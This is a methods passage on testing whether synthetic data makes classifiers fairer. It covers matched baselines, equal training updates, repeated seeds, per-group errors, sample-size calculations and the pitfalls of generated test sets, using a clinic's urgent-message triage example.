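Published work often doesn't test whether generated data has reduced bias. Zhang and colleagues checked what seven papers on generating tabular data had measured. Six explicitly measured how useful the data was for a downstream task, but only two measured fairness, and both of those propose methods designed to make data fairer. *EPIC*, which generates rows for rare classes, did not measure fairness. Zhang and colleagues chose the papers to cover different kinds of method, so the result isn't an estimate for the whole field.

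One recommended method is to train the classifier on synthetic data, test it on real data and report two fairness measures alongside accuracy: the statistical parity difference and the equalized odds gap, which averages the differences between groups in true and false positive rates. The method also includes checking how much of the real data's variety the generated data covers, with separate results for each subgroup. More variety doesn't guarantee more fairness, since the added examples of a small group may be less realistic than those of a large one. A team that adds generated data to its real data should run the same tests on a classifier trained on both, because that is the classifier it will use.

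### Training matched classifiers

Suppose the clinic trains on 450 non-urgent and 50 urgent messages, and a generator writes 400 more urgent ones. Each version of the training set answers a different question:

| Training data | Urgent / non-urgent | Compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Real messages | 50 / 450 | – | – |
| B. Real messages, each urgent one used nine times | 450 / 450 | A | The effect of balancing the classes |
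| C. Real messages and 400 generated urgent ones | 450 / 450 | B | The effect of what the generator wrote |
| D. Real messages and 400 new real urgent ones | 450 / 450 | C | What generated messages lack compared with real ones |

If the classifier trained with generated messages (C) beats the one trained on the original data (A) but not the one trained with added copies of real messages (B), balancing helped and the generator was unnecessary. Few teams can afford to train one with newly labelled messages (D), but even a small version shows whether labelling more messages would be a better use of money. If the prompts also ask for more older patients, B should contain copies in the same proportions, so that B and C differ only in content.

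The classifiers should also be trained with the same number of parameter updates, which was not done for the baseline in Inoshita's benchmark. In batches of 32, ten passes over the 900 messages in B or C take 290 updates, while ten passes over the 500 in A take 160, so A needs about 18 passes to match. Extra passes can make a classifier memorise its training data, so the team should save several checkpoints of each classifier and pick the one that performs best on real validation data.

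Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, show how much a fair baseline changes the conclusions. They trained BERT on five text tasks, starting from about 10 or 20 real examples. They stopped training only when validation performance had not improved for 50 passes. The table gives the average score (accuracy or macro F1) across the tasks, with 15 runs per setting.

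| Training data | About 10 real examples | About 20 real examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Real + copies | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| Real + back-translation | 48.8 | 57.4 |
| Real + GPT-3.5 paraphrases | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| Real + new GPT-3.5 examples (three samples in the prompt) | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| Real + extra real examples | 66.1 | 70.7 |

Once the baseline had trained long enough, copying and rewording the real examples added almost nothing. New examples from GPT-3.5 still helped, though less than extra real ones. On a set of voice commands, careful training alone raised the baseline from the 48.6 reported in earlier work to 66.8.

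Generated examples lost their advantage when Piedboeuf and Langlais trained on several hundred real examples for only four to eight passes. Copying real examples then raised the average score from 75.8 to 78.6, while adding GPT-3.5 examples lowered it to 71.6. All their training sets had classes of equal size, so these results don't show how well generated examples work for a rare class.

The classifiers being compared also need the same training schedule, because a team that changes both the data and the schedule can't tell which one caused the change in results. In the study of chest scans, training on a mix of 500 real image slices and 40,000 generated ones gave a score of 0.16 on the worst-served group. Training on the generated slices first and then on 585 real ones gave 0.52.

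Adding urgent examples makes a classifier flag more messages, so the team also needs to choose decision thresholds carefully. It can set each classifier's threshold on real validation data so that all have the same false alarm rate, and then compare their recall.

### Repeating the training

A single training run is weak evidence about whether a classifier is fair. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained the same small neural network 50 times on census data to predict high incomes. The F1 score barely changed from run to run, but the gap in error rates between men and women varied widely. Almost all of that variation came from the random order of the training examples rather than the network's random starting weights. Predictions were least stable for women with high incomes, the rarest combination of group and label.

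The team should train each version of the classifier with at least five random seeds that change the order of the data, and report the average and the spread. If it reported only the fairest run, the result would mostly reflect luck. If the budget allows, the team should also generate the data more than once, since another batch from the same prompt could give a different result.

### Breaking down the errors

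A group's overall error rate doesn't show how many of the errors are serious, such as missed urgent messages. Suppose the test set has 100 messages from older patients, 10 of them urgent. A classifier that misses all 10 and raises no false alarms makes 10 errors, the same number as one that finds eight of the 10 and raises eight false alarms. The team needs the recall for each class, the overall error rate for each group, and the rates of missed urgent messages and false alarms within each group.

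These figures rest on small numbers. For a recall *p* measured on *n* items, the 95% interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 urgent test messages and a recall of 60%, the 95% margin of error is 14 percentage points either way. The formula is unreliable for the urgent messages from older patients because there are only three. Even if the classifier finds all three, an exact calculation gives a 95% interval for recall from 29% to 100%.

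### How many test items a comparison needs

Suppose the clinic wants to detect a rise in recall from 60% to 65%. By the usual standard, the test should have an 80% chance of finding a real change of that size at the 5% significance level. If it scores the two classifiers on separate test sets, each needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.65 \times 0.35)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

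urgent messages. Scoring both classifiers on the same messages takes fewer, because a message that both find, or both miss, says nothing about which is better. If *ψ* is the share of urgent messages on which they disagree and *d* is the difference in recall, the number needed is about 7.84*ψ*/*d*². For a 5-point rise:

| Found only by the new classifier | Found only by the old one | Urgent messages needed |
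|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | 220 |
| 10% | 5% | 470 |
| 15% | 10% | 780 |
| 26% | 21% | 1,470 |

In the last row, the two classifiers' errors are unrelated. Even then, the clinic needs one set of 1,470 messages instead of two.

Suppose the clinic tests both classifiers on 500 urgent messages. The old one finds 300 and the new one 325. The new one finds 50 that the old one missed (*b*) and misses 25 that the old one found (*c*). The difference in recall and its standard error are

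$$\frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{25}{500} = 5\%, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{73.75}}{500} \approx 1.7\%$$

so the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 8.4 points. McNemar's test, which compares *b* with *c*, gives a p-value of about 0.004. If the clinic ignored the pairing, the interval would run from −1 to 11 points, and it would wrongly conclude that the data showed no clear improvement. With only 50 urgent messages, a result of five against two would have a p-value of 0.45.

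If the team trains each classifier with several seeds, it can calculate the share of runs in which the new classifier finds each message and subtract the share for the old one. The average of these differences is the difference in recall, and their standard deviation divided by √*n* is its standard error. More seeds reduce the noise from training, but they can't make up for a small test set. If some patients sent several messages, the calculation should treat each patient as one unit.

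A change in the gap between groups is harder to detect because it combines the uncertainty of both groups. If the test set has 500 urgent messages from younger patients and 50 from older ones, and the two classifiers disagree on 15% of each group's messages, the 95% interval for the change is about 11 percentage points either way. Ten times as many messages from younger patients would hardly narrow it. Detecting a 5-point change takes about 940 urgent messages from each group. Urgent messages from older patients make up 1.5% of the clinic's incoming mail, so a random sample would need about 63,000 messages to include 940 of them.

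Sampling by age group reduces the number of messages the clinic has to label. It can label 9,400 messages from older patients to find 940 urgent ones, then weight the groups by their real shares when it computes overall accuracy. If even that is too expensive, it should report the interval and accept that the effect on older patients is unknown.

Checking many measures creates false alarms. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, evaluated 90 combinations of fairness measure and résumé version. Even if there were no bias, we would expect four or five to pass an uncorrected 5% threshold by chance. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. A team can also choose one main measure in advance, such as recall on older patients' urgent messages.

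### The problem with generated test sets

If a team makes up for this shortage of real test items by generating more with the same generator that produced its training data, the test set will share the training data's biases, and the classifier will score higher for having learned them. In Proebsting and Poliak's study, for example, the give-away words helped classifiers because they appeared in both the training and the test data.

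The one-feature example shows how this can hide a gap between groups. The classifier trained with the flawed generator flags every message that scores below −0.22. Suppose the generator's urgent messages average −1.5 for both age groups, while real ones average −1 for younger patients and −0.5 for older ones.

| Test set | Recall, younger | Recall, older | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated messages | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
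| Real messages | 78% | 61% | 17 points |

A larger generated test set would only make the wrong answer look more precise.

Experiments on translation suggest that asking a model for varied test texts doesn't stop those texts from favoring it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write test texts in languages with few written resources, such as Bemba and Aymara, then translate all the texts and score the translations. The prompt asked for varied topics, lengths and styles. On average, each model ranked its own translations first. A smaller advantage remained when an independent program did the scoring, so part of the advantage came from the texts themselves. Each model's texts also resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even on different topics. A classifier trained on one model's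 writing could gain a similar advantage on that model's test items, though Xu and colleagues did not test classifiers.

*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) reports that fairness measures computed on synthetic test data closely matched those computed on real data. But its method is meant for testing an existing classifier, such as a bank's loan model, which may not have been trained on data from the same generator.

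The study of chest scans used a generated test set and a small real one to evaluate classifiers trained on real scans, and compared both results with those from a much larger real test set. For groups with fewer than 1,500 slices in the small real set, the generated set gave the better estimate, with an average error of 0.08 in the Matthews correlation coefficient, compared with 0.18 for the small real set. For larger groups, the small real set was better, by 0.07 to 0.18. However, the generator was trained on a pool of scans that also supplied most of the large real test set, so its training drew on information that a team with few real scans wouldn't have.

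A generated test set is therefore most useful for deciding where to collect real data. Yashwant and colleagues recommend using different model families to write test items and to score them, and a team should also avoid testing with the generator that wrote its training data. If a generated test set suggests that the classifier misses strokes in older patients, the clinic can label more real messages from those patients first. It should keep the threshold it chose on real validation data, because adjusting it to the generated messages would hide some of the difference between generated and real messages.
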